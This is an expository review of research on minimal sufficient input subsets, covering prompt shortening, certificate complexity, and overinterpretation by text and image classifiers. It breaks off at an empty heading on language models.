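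Researchers have applied delta debugging to prompts. Programmers use this algorithm to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. It splits the text into two pieces and checks whether either is enough alone. If neither is, it tries removing each piece in turn, and if that also fails, it splits the text into smaller pieces. When only one of 1,024 elements matters, halving finds it in at most 20 tests, but the search needs more tests when the necessary elements are scattered.

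The result is 1-minimal, meaning that it stops being sufficient if it loses any one element, as does a subset from backward selection. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses the algorithm to shorten the descriptions that route an AI agent to the right skill. It assumes that the test is monotone, in which case the result would be fully minimal.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging to shorten a 1,749-character worked example in a prompt. The prompt asks a model to turn programming requests into logical expressions. The search kept a shorter version only if the model produced the same expressions as before for two test inputs, both times it was asked. They ran six open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

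| Model | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.8% | 78.4% |

On average, 65.3% of the example was unnecessary. The two largest models needed the least of the example, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma needed less than the 24-billion-parameter Mistral. The searches removed 72.6% of the characters in the notes on how one request relates to the next, and 42.6% of those in labels such as "P1".

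Alfageeh and colleagues then ran each model ten more times with its shortened example. At temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced the original constraints every time. Mistral left out one expression in nine of its ten runs, even though its shortened example had passed the repeated check during the search. So two matching outputs are weak evidence that a shortened prompt is reliable.

The shortened examples also varied in how well they worked on other models. At temperature 0, the example from Gemma gave an average accuracy of 96.7% on the other five models, while the one from Qwen-2.5-32B gave no usable output on any of them.

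Alfageeh and colleagues call the parts that remain the "causal core" of the prompt. But delta debugging stops at one 1-minimal subset, and removing parts in a different order might have led to another. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the amount removed fell from 70.4% to 55.7% when only the temperature changed. The study used one worked example and two test inputs, so it shows that much of this prompt was redundant for those inputs, but it doesn't show which parts of prompts models need in general.

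## What do per-input subsets show that a fixed set of features cannot?

The part of a review or prompt that is enough for one decision may not be enough for the next. A stronger kind of sparsity would be a single set of features that is enough for every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call this a global sufficient reason, and define it as a set S for which

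f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for all inputs x and z

Here (x_S; z_rest) takes its values from x on S and from z elsewhere, so the features outside S may have any value. If S is small, the classifier has a fixed sparse structure.

Suppose the features are yes/no values and every combination can occur. If changing feature 7 alone reverses the output for even one input, every global sufficient reason must contain feature 7, because the two versions of that input are identical on all other features. A minimal global sufficient reason leaves out any feature that never changes the output. The classifier therefore has only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, as Bassan and colleagues prove.

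A single input can have many subset-minimal sufficient subsets. In a majority vote of 11 bits that are all 1, any six bits guarantee the result, so there are 462 such subsets, while the fixed set contains all 11 bits.

The argument for a unique fixed set requires every combination of values to be possible. If two columns of a table agree in every input that occurs, a fixed set for those inputs can leave out either one.

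### Same fixed set, different subsets

A selector is a function whose address bits determine which of its data bits is the output. With three address bits there are eight data bits, numbered 0 to 7. The address 101 is binary for 5, so the output is data bit 5.

The fixed set contains all 11 bits because each one affects the output for some inputs. Every data bit has an address that selects it, and changing an address bit changes the output if the newly selected data bit differs from the old one. But for any one input, the three address bits and the selected data bit are enough to guarantee the output, so four bits suffice. With 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, 11 of the 1,034 bits are enough, or about 1%.

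Other functions with the same fixed set behave differently. Parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd, needs every bit of every input. OR needs only one bit to guarantee a 1, but all of them to guarantee a 0. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) uses a function called Tribes, which divides the bits into blocks and outputs 1 if every block contains a 1. Guaranteeing a 1 takes a single 1 from each block, while guaranteeing a 0 takes a whole block of zeros.

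| Function | Size of the fixed set | Smallest subset for an output of 1 | Smallest subset for an output of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector, 11 bits | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Majority, 11 bits | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Parity, 11 bits | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| OR, 11 bits | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Tribes, 3 blocks of 4 bits | 12 | 3 | 4 |

The fixed set is the whole input in every row, so it reveals none of these differences.

Allowing some exceptions doesn't necessarily make the fixed set smaller. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues observe that strict global reasons often include nearly all features, and they define a probabilistic version in which the set has to preserve the output with at least a given average probability when the other features take random values. For the 11-bit selector with random bits, leaving out one data bit preserves the output with probability 7/8 + 1/8 × 1/2, or about 0.94.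 Leaving out one address bit instead preserves it with probability 0.75. At a threshold of 0.95, the fixed set still needs all 11 bits.

### Certificates

In complexity theory, a set of features that guarantees the output for one input is a certificate. If C(f, x) is the size of the smallest certificate for input x, the certificate complexity of the function is the largest such size:

C(f) = maxₓ C(f, x)

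This maximum is 4 for the 11-bit selector and 11 for both parity and OR, though OR reaches 11 only on the all-zeros input. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, instead use the average over random inputs, which is 11 for parity but only about 1.005 for OR. The average better describes what a user of OR would usually see, while the maximum shows that short explanations are not always available.

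Knowing that small certificates exist can make them much easier to find, but only for some functions. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies functions of n bits with a certificate complexity of at most k. If the function is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, a classic search needs only n calls to the function. The search removes unnecessary features one at a time, and a feature it can't remove now will still be necessary later, so it checks each feature only once.

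Blanc and colleagues reduced the number of calls to the order of k⁸ log n. This is an improvement only if k is tiny compared with n, since k⁸ already exceeds 200 million when k is 11. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) then reduced the number to the order of C(f) log n, which is the best possible. If the function is not monotone, the number of calls can grow as 2^k.

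For a monotone function, every subset-minimal certificate has at most C(f) features, so finding any one of them is good enough. The selector isn't monotone, and its subset-minimal certificates can be very long. If every data bit is 1, keeping all the data bits guarantees an output of 1 whatever the address, and dropping any one of them breaks the guarantee. With 10 address bits, this certificate has 1,024 bits, although 11 would be enough. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives this example for any values of the data bits, but it works only if they are all equal.

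### Size, number and variety

Unlike a certificate, an SIS needs to work with only one mask, but the size and number of these subsets can still show something about a classifier's form. Carter and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of function.

For a linear score, the subsets are often short and change with the input. Take four features with values of −1 or 1, a mask of 0 and the score

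f = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

with τ at 2. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the search returns {1}, {2} and {3}, and then stops because feature 4 scores only 1. For (−1, 1, 1, 1), the full score is exactly 2. The search returns {2} and stops, because the remaining features add up to −1.

No weight is zero, and every feature can change the decision. For example, changing x₄ to −1 in the second input lowers the score to 0, which reverses the decision. But feature 4 never appears in an SIS for this decision, because one of the other features is always enough alone. Pooling the subsets from every input would therefore miss a feature that belongs to the fixed set. This can't happen with certificates, because Bassan and colleagues prove that each feature in the minimal fixed set is necessary for some input, and so belongs to every certificate for that input.

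A classifier's weights don't reliably show which features belong in the fixed set either. If a classifier accepts an input when 10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ is at least 10, and each feature is 0 or 1, then x₃ never affects the decision despite its nonzero weight. Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest fixed set is easy for decision trees but coNP-complete for linear classifiers, so a fast general method for linear classifiers is unlikely. Finding a smallest certificate for one input is instead easy for linear classifiers and hard for decision trees.

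The earlier score, max(0.9·x₁·x₂, 0.8·x₃), is OR-like and has two SISs, {1, 2} and {3}. Replacing the maximum with a minimum makes it AND-like, and the only SIS is then {1, 2, 3}.

The size of an SIS indicates how much evidence the classifier needs when the rest of the input is masked, and the number of disjoint subsets indicates how much spare evidence the input contains. This count is conservative because the subsets cannot overlap.

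Variety between inputs is harder to interpret. In a review, a feature is a word at a given position, so the positions in the subsets will vary even if the classifier relies only on the word "awful". A fixed list of words, but not of positions, would fully describe such a classifier. To find out whether the evidence itself varies, one has to compare the words in the subsets.

### Clustering the subsets

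Carter and colleagues collected the subsets from all inputs that received the same decision and grouped similar ones with DBSCAN. This algorithm forms a cluster wherever many items lie close together and leaves isolated items out. It requires only a distance between each pair of subsets.

For reviews, they used the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of words in common. "Creme brulee decadent" and "incredible creme brulee" share two of their four distinct words, so the distance is 0.5. For handwritten digits, they used the energy distance

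D = 2·E‖X₁ − X₂‖ − E‖X₁ − X₁′‖ − E‖X₂ − X₂′‖

where X₁ and X₁′ are the positions of random pixels in one subset, and X₂ and X₂′ are those of random pixels in the other. Two similar strokes in slightly different places are close by this measure, even if they have no pixel in common.

For one of the DNA-binding proteins, the subsets formed two clusters, one of mostly unbroken sequences and one of rarer sequences with gaps, such as TGCTGAC---GCA-TT. A convolutional network's subsets for the digit 4 formed eight clusters, including one of parallel slanted lines, which Carter and colleagues say never occur in other digits.

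The clusters can also help explain a mistake. Carter and colleagues slightly altered an image of a 9 so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The change was hard to interpret by eye, but the subsets for the new decision resembled the typical subsets for a 4.

They then compared this network with a fully connected one, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel. Their test accuracy was similar, at 99.1% for the convolutional network and 98.3% for the fully connected one. But most clusters of subsets for the digit 4 contained subsets from only one of the networks. The convolutional network's subsets were connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's were pixels spread across all of it. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is more likely to mistake other characters for a 4 if they share a stroke with it.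 This is plausible, but they don't report testing it on other characters.

The beer-aroma experiment compared the LSTM with a convolutional network that looks at three words at a time. Their predictions were about equally accurate, correlating with the real ratings at 0.756 and 0.741. These are some of the clusters for positive predictions:

| Common subsets in the cluster | Share from the LSTM |
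|---|---|
| delicious | 0% |
| very nice | 0% |
| rich chocolate; very rich | 20% |
| great; amazing; wonderful | 21% |
| best smelling; pineapple mango | 47% |
| complex aroma | 70% |

Words such as "delicious" express approval without mentioning smell. Carter and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is worse at separating aroma from other qualities, such as taste and appearance. The percentages are hard to interpret because the convolutional network probably contributed more subsets overall. In 12 of the 13 clusters for positive predictions, fewer than half of the subsets came from the LSTM. An LSTM share of 21% may therefore be close to chance. The clusters with no LSTM subsets are better evidence for the conclusion.

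In both comparisons, subsets from one network usually failed to reach the threshold on the other. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. But with only one network of each kind, the comparisons can't separate the effect of the design from chance differences in training.

### Counting explanations of photographs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for several sufficient subsets of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of VGG, a standard convolutional network. These groups, which they call minimal sufficient explanations, could overlap, unlike the subsets in an SIS collection.

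For 80% of the images, at most 10 patches, or about a fifth of the area, were enough. Ten patches chosen from a heatmap were enough for only about half the images.

The number of explanations for a typical image is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per image if explanations may not share a patch, and about five if they may share one. But in a more detailed breakdown of the same search, 79% of images have only one explanation without sharing, and 59% have only one with sharing. These percentages are too high to fit the averages. Even in that breakdown, nearly a fifth of images had two or more explanations with no patch in common, which a single heatmap would not make clear.

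The researchers display them in a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three explanations that overlap as little as possible. Below each one, the graph shows how the classifier's confidence changes as patches are removed one by one. The top explanations work like an OR of ANDs, since any one group of patches is enough as long as all its patches are present.

In one study, 60 students answered 10 questions each. For each question, they saw two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the classifier would recognise more confidently. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, while those with two kinds of heatmap averaged 5.4 and 5.3, close to guessing. Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph, and those who saw only the explanations at the top, without the effect of removing patches, scored significantly lower.

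The graph took longer to read than a heatmap, and the test favoured it. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review of the work, the task used images with multiple explanations. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The result shows that people can use the graph to predict how the classifier treats parts of the same photograph, but not that they could predict its behaviour on a new one.

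Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied the same kind of search to 13 networks, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs for each. For every explanation, they then removed patches one at a time and counted the smaller groups that kept at least half of the original confidence. A high count means confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, which they call compositional behaviour. They call a network disjunctive if it has many small explanations, any one of which is enough on its own.

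| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation | Smaller groups that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C1 (newer convolutional) | 9.5 | 6.4 | 592 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with features of transformer design) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
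| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Larger explanations contain a greater number of smaller groups, so the last column partly reflects the size of the explanations. But size can't be the whole reason, because ConvNeXt-T had nine times as many of these groups as ResNet50-C1 despite slightly smaller explanations. The older convolutional networks don't fit the disjunctive pattern well either, since they had the fewest explanations.

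Distilling DeiT-S, a transformer, by training it to imitate a convolutional network reduced its count from 2,408 to 468 and made its explanations smaller and more numerous. So the way a network combines evidence depends on its training as well as its architecture.

Further experiments by Jiang and colleagues pointed to normalisation, the step that rescales signals inside a network, as the main cause. They had expected it to be the choice between convolution and attention, which transformers use to relate different parts of an image. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many images at once, made networks less compositional than methods that rescale each image separately.

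### Do small subsets mean a simple model?

If every input has a small certificate, this does limit one kind of complexity. A decision tree examines one feature at a time and chooses the next according to the answers so far. Its depth is the largest number of features it ever has to examine. If D(f) is the depth of the shallowest tree that computes f, then

C(f) ≤ D(f) ≤ C(f)²

as Blanc and colleagues recall in *Certification with an NP oracle*. A function whose certificates never need more than 11 features can therefore always be computed by looking at 121 or fewer.

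The whole tree can still be very large, because each answer can lead to a different next feature. For the selector with 10 address bits, the tree is only 11 levels deep but has 2,048 endpoints. This selector is easy to describe, because the address is the number of the data bit it selects. If a table instead assigns the data bits to the addresses in a scrambled order, every input still has a sufficient subset of 11 bits, but most such tables take about 8,800 bits to write down. An explanation that lists the address and data bit 611 reveals only one of the table's 1,024 rows.

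The 2021 algorithm of Blanc, Lange and Tan uses this gap between one path and the whole tree by following a single path through a tree that may be far too large to build. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most stabilizes the output under random changes to the others, fixing it at its value in the input. The guarantee holds for most inputs, with a small error allowed, if all combinations of yes/no values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

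An SIS is much weaker evidence of simplicity than a certificate. For example, with parity on 11 bits, a mask of zeros and an input with five ones, BackSelect masks the zeros first, since this doesn't change the output, and then the ones. The last bit it masks is a 1, and parity gives 1 for that bit alone, so FindSIS returns a single bit. The same happens for every input with an odd number of ones. Parity always depends on all 11 bits, but it has one-bit subsets here because the mask sets the other ten bits to zero.

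The short subsets in beer reviews and photographs therefore don't establish that a network could decide by looking at only a few features, even if those features differed for each input. Long subsets wouldn't show that a network is complicated, either. For example, a one-line program can compute parity, even though every bit is needed to guarantee the output.

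## Do classifiers stay confident on fragments that mean nothing to people?

A reader can see why "creme brulee decadent", a subset of a beer review, would go with a high aroma rating. Other sufficient subsets make no sense to people. One network gave the same answer to a question after researchers had deleted every word except "did", and others identified the object in a photograph from about two dozen scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which occurs when parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful give a classifier strong evidence for a class. Unlike adversarial examples, a better-known way to fool classifiers, these subsets leave the remaining words and pixels unchanged.

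### Questions reduced to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found the effect in language, using a method they call input reduction. It resembles backward selection. At each step, it deletes the word that matters least to the predicted label y, where the importance of word xᵢ is the fall in confidence when that word goes:

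g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Input reduction estimates each word's importance from the gradient to save calls to the network, and it stops when the next deletion would change the predicted label. To find the shortest possible inputs, Feng and colleagues added a beam search that also tries deleting other words of low importance. Unlike the SIS search, input reduction deletes words instead of masking them and sets no confidence threshold.

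The experiments covered three tasks, with one network for each. In SQuAD, the network answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The search shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence, and left the paragraph, picture or first sentence complete.

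In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the network gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Confidence did not always rise. In an SNLI example, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street". The network correctly classified this as a contradiction with 0.977 confidence. When the second sentence was reduced to "dancing", which agrees with the first, the network still predicted a contradiction with 0.706 confidence.

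The search reduced inputs to an average of 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. A question can lose its meaning long before it gets that short. In one example, the paragraph included where the Panthers and the Broncos each practised before a Super Bowl, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The search deleted "Broncos" first, so the question no longer specified a team. The network's confidence stayed near 0.9 as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super?", and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only after the search deleted "Where".

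To check whether the reduced inputs were as meaningless as they looked, Feng and colleagues used 200 correctly classified examples from each task, showing the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. In a separate test, workers saw an original with two shortened versions of the same length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

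| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The networks gave the same answers on both versions because the search rejected any change that altered the answer.

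When people saw only the words that input reduction kept, they lost most of their accuracy on SQuAD and on SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. They did almost as well as before on SNLI pairs where the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Asked to choose between the kept words and random ones, people split almost evenly on most tasks, so the kept words seemed little better to them than random ones, though they did prefer the kept words on VQA.

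The Tesla example shows that the network needed almost nothing from the question. The network still had the complete paragraph, though, so the word "did" was not enough on its own to produce the answer. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and a quiz game, where the input has only one part.

A different SNLI network gave the same label as the first for 81.3% of 150 reduced inputs, so the effect was not peculiar to one network. Input reduction also gave similar results on versions of the SQuAD network saved throughout its training, even early ones, which suggests that training for too long was not the cause.

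### Photographs with 5% of their pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for the same effect in photographs. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds. They trained three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, and ran the exact backward search on every test image that a network classified with at least 99% confidence. The network also had to be at least 99% confident on each subset.

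| Network | Test images at 99% confidence or more (of 10,000) | Average subset | Approximate number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7,829 | 2.36% | 24 |
| ResNet18 | 8,596 | 2.53% | 26 |
| VGG16 | 9,048 | 2.18% | 22 |

Neural networks are often overconfident, so 99% confidence may be easier to reach than it sounds. Carter and colleagues therefore adjusted one network of each kind so that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, then searched for subsets again. The average subset grew to 2.94% of the image for ResNet20, 3.54% for ResNet18 and 8.26% for VGG16, though only 23 images still reached 99% confidence on VGG16. Overconfidence therefore explains part of why the subsets are so small, but it can't explain most of it for the two ResNets.

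They then kept only the 5% of pixels (about 51) that the search masked last in each test image and set the rest to the average colour. The networks had been trained only on full photographs.

| Network | Accuracy on full photographs | On the chosen 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% |

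Accuracy on the chosen pixels was almost the same as on full photographs, while accuracy on random pixels was about chance level for ten classes. The networks were also slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full photographs, by an average of 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16.

Both results follow partly from how the search works. It looks for pixels that support the network's original prediction, right or wrong, and keeps the confidence as high as it can at every step. A successful search therefore preserves accuracy and may well raise confidence. Its success with so few pixels on nearly every image is more surprising.

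Carter and colleagues also examined a network that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. Its sufficient subsets looked just as nonsensical, although some earlier work suggested that such networks rely on more meaningful features. The evidence is a set of example images, with no measured rate.

### Can people recognise the same pixels?

Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to sort masked photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used 100 photographs, ten per class, that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw every photograph with 5% of its pixels visible, then 30%, then 50%. The researchers used backward selection to choose which pixels to show.

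| Pixels kept | Average human accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% | 4.8 points |
| 30% | 40.0% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 68.2% | 3.6 points |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did a little better because colour gives some clues, such as blue for the sky behind an airplane. They cite a human accuracy of roughly 94% on full photographs, but that figure comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2011 account of classifying CIFAR-10 by hand, not from the same four people.

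Four people is a very small sample, but the gap between 19.2% and 94% is so wide that the sample size matters little. The volunteers had no training images to learn from, so the test measures what people recognise at first sight, and practice might have improved their results. They did have one advantage, because the 5% images contained about twice as many pixels as the networks typically needed for 99% confidence.

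### Larger photographs

Carter and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network on ImageNet using Batched Gradient SIS, their faster gradient-based search. On average, 9.14% of an image's pixels, or about 8,200 in a 299 by 299 image, were enough to reach the 90% confidence threshold.

The average subset size varied widely between classes. Among the 23,080 validation images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, the average subset covered 40.0% of the image for English foxhounds and 28.4% for bee-eaters, but only 1.1% for bearskin hats and 1.3% for bath towels.

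Many of the subsets lay outside the object that gives the image its label. For a pizza, the pixels were mostly along the edge of the plate and on the table. The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of pixels in the sky. The search often masked the most prominent parts of the object first.

Some of these examples may mean something to people. A person who saw only bamboo might well guess "panda", and the outline of a plate suggests food. Such subsets show that the background can be enough for the decision, a familiar weakness of image classifiers. Patches of sky are a better example of overinterpretation, because nothing about them suggests a traffic light. Carter and colleagues did not repeat the test with volunteers on ImageNet, so the claim that people could not recognise these subsets is based on how the examples look.

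In a random sample of 1,000 images, the subsets were concentrated along the borders. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The border pixels were sufficient, but the same gradient-based search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, so the search may partly explain why the subsets contained those pixels instead of others.

### Training new networks on the fragments

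A network trained only on complete photographs might respond to a masked one in some accidental way. If so, the chosen pixels would be of little use to any other network. To test this, Carter and colleagues used one network to choose 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 training and test image, and masked the rest. They then trained new networks of that type and the other two types on the masked training images, and tested them on the masked test images.

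| Network that chose the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

New networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels reached only 50.25% to 53.66% accuracy. That is about five times as good as guessing, so even random pixels contain a fair amount of information about the class. The chosen pixels contain far more, and Carter and colleagues conclude that they are valid statistical patterns in the dataset.

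The accuracy in the table depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network learned from them. A ResNet20 reached 94.88% using only the 5% of each photograph's pixels that ResNet18 chose, compared with 92.52% using full photographs. A masked image cannot contain more of the scene than the full one, so the choice of pixels must have added something. The search chose the pixels using ResNet18's predictions, for the test images as well as the training images.

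On CIFAR-10-C, a harder set of test images with added noise, blur and other damage, new networks trained on the chosen pixels were also about as accurate as networks trained on full photographs. For ResNet18, both reached about 75%.

The new networks, trained only on the chosen pixels, did badly on full test images. ResNet20 and ResNet18 classified about 21% correctly, and VGG16 about 42%. Carter and colleagues point out that full images are unfamiliar to a network that has seen only 5% of each one, and that it may not rely on the same features as the original. The retraining results therefore show what a network can learn from those pixels, not what the original network had learned.

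Existing networks could not make much use of one another's pixels either. The ResNet18 that chose a set of 5% subsets classified 94.8% of them correctly. Networks trained on full photographs did far worse on the same subsets:

- another ResNet18, trained from a different random start, got 25.8% right
- VGG16 got 27.5%
- ResNet20 got 29.2%

Any of the networks could learn to classify the subsets, but only the network they came from could classify them without further training. Even a network with the same design and training data could not. This is hard to reconcile with Carter and colleagues' statement that the subsets contain no "model-specific features". They infer that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 are good enough for high accuracy, and that chance affects which ones a network learns. On SNLI, by contrast, a second network gave the same label to 81.3% of the reduced inputs.

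They repeated the retraining on ImageNet, using 10% of each image's pixels. In the table, the original networks were trained on full photographs, and the new ones on images masked in the same way as the test images.

| Network and pixels | Original network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, all pixels | 77.2% | – |
| Inception v3, chosen 10% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| Inception v3, random 10% | 0.8% | 64.5% |
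| ResNet50, all pixels | 76.1% | – |
| ResNet50, chosen 10% | 45.1% | 65.7% |
| ResNet50, random 10% | 0.3% | 55.7% |

The ImageNet results are weaker than those on CIFAR-10. The original ResNet50 lost 31 points of accuracy on its own chosen pixels. A new Inception v3 trained on chosen pixels was nearly six points less accurate than the original was on full photographs, a loss that Carter and colleagues describe as small. More importantly, a new Inception v3 trained on random pixels reached 64.5%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the search. Random pixels even did slightly better than chosen ones (85.4% to 83.7%) on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

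A random tenth of a large photograph still has almost 9,000 pixels spread evenly over the scene, which may be enough to show its rough layout. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore much better evidence that the search found pixels more informative to the classifier than random ones.

### Smaller subsets for wrong answers

Carter and colleagues also found that the CIFAR-10 images each network misclassified had smaller subsets, on average, than the images it classified correctly. This was true for all three networks at every threshold. They found the same on a sample of 2,000 damaged images from CIFAR-10-C.

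Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, and they conclude from this that overinterpretation may do practical harm. They had reason to expect larger subsets for the misclassified images, because the networks were less confident about them. An image that starts with lower confidence should reach the threshold sooner as the search masks its pixels, which would leave a larger subset.

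This conclusion depends on using the size of a subset to measure how much meaning it contains. The evidence for that measure is that the four volunteers recognised more photographs as the share of pixels shown rose from 5% to 50%. Most sufficient subsets on CIFAR-10 contain a smaller share of pixels than any image the volunteers saw. People would probably find subsets of 2% and 3% equally unrecognisable, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

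### Newer image classifiers

Few studies have directly repeated this test on newer models. Carter and colleagues applied the gradient-based search to one vision transformer, which had an ImageNet accuracy of 83.9%, and showed an example in which the model was confident on a subset that looks nonsensical. The example shows that overinterpretation can happen in a transformer, but not how often it does.

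The closest larger study is *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025). They used ReX, the search that repeatedly divides an image into parts, to compare 15 image classifiers of five types on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers included vision transformers with up to about a billion parameters. The kept pixels only had to preserve the most likely class, with no minimum confidence.

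| Type of network (three of each) | Average share of the image kept | Accuracy on 500 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA (transformer) | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception (convolutional) | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

Newer networks also have small sufficient subsets. ConvNeXt and EVA needed the least of the image, which Kelly and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting. They also found that networks of different types kept largely different pixels. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlap for the best network of each type ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

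The search method has a large effect on these sizes. Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image in this study but only 9.14% in Carter and colleagues' study, which required 90% confidence. The images and exact training also differed between the studies, but ReX starts with large blocks, while the gradient-based search can select scattered pixels from the start.

The study by Kelly and colleagues supports the finding that a small part of an image can be enough for a classifier, but it does not show whether that part would be meaningless to people, because they did not ask people to classify the remaining pixels. They cite earlier work in which the sets from ReX almost always lay within, or overlapped, the region that a person had outlined. In one of their examples, the best networks of every type classified a grey fox as a hyena, and the sets contained pixels from the middle and rear of its body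 but not the black-striped tail that people use to recognise the species. Those pixels are incomplete evidence, but they still show part of the animal.

This finding also contradicts the earlier result about misclassified images. In all 15 networks, misclassified images had larger subsets than correctly classified ones, by an average of 2.6 percentage points of image area. The different criteria may explain the disagreement. If a network scores two classes almost equally, masking a few pixels can change which one ranks first, so a search that has to preserve the top class must keep more of the image. Until someone tests both criteria on the same networks, subset size is not a reliable sign of an error.

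### Medical images

Recent studies of medical classifiers have mostly not tested for overinterpretation. Kelly and colleagues (2026) computed minimal sufficient sets of pixels for a brain-scan classifier and a skin-lesion classifier, then used the pixel values to make small edits that would change a healthy classification to a diseased one. They did not test whether doctors could recognise the sets.

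In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) cut squares of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of images in 13 cancer datasets, and trained four types of network on each set of squares. Most squares showed only background, but the networks' accuracy was sometimes as high as 93%.

Much of that accuracy probably comes from guessing the more common class. On one skin dataset, all four types of network scored exactly 93.42% on all four corners, as they would if each gave every image the same label. Okonoda and colleagues also report tests with equal numbers of images per class. But in one of these, on slides of colorectal tissue, an Inception network's scores on three corners again match those of always giving the same answer. Backgrounds can reveal a diagnosis, as the rulers in skin-cancer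 photographs did, but these figures are weak evidence that they do.

### Language models

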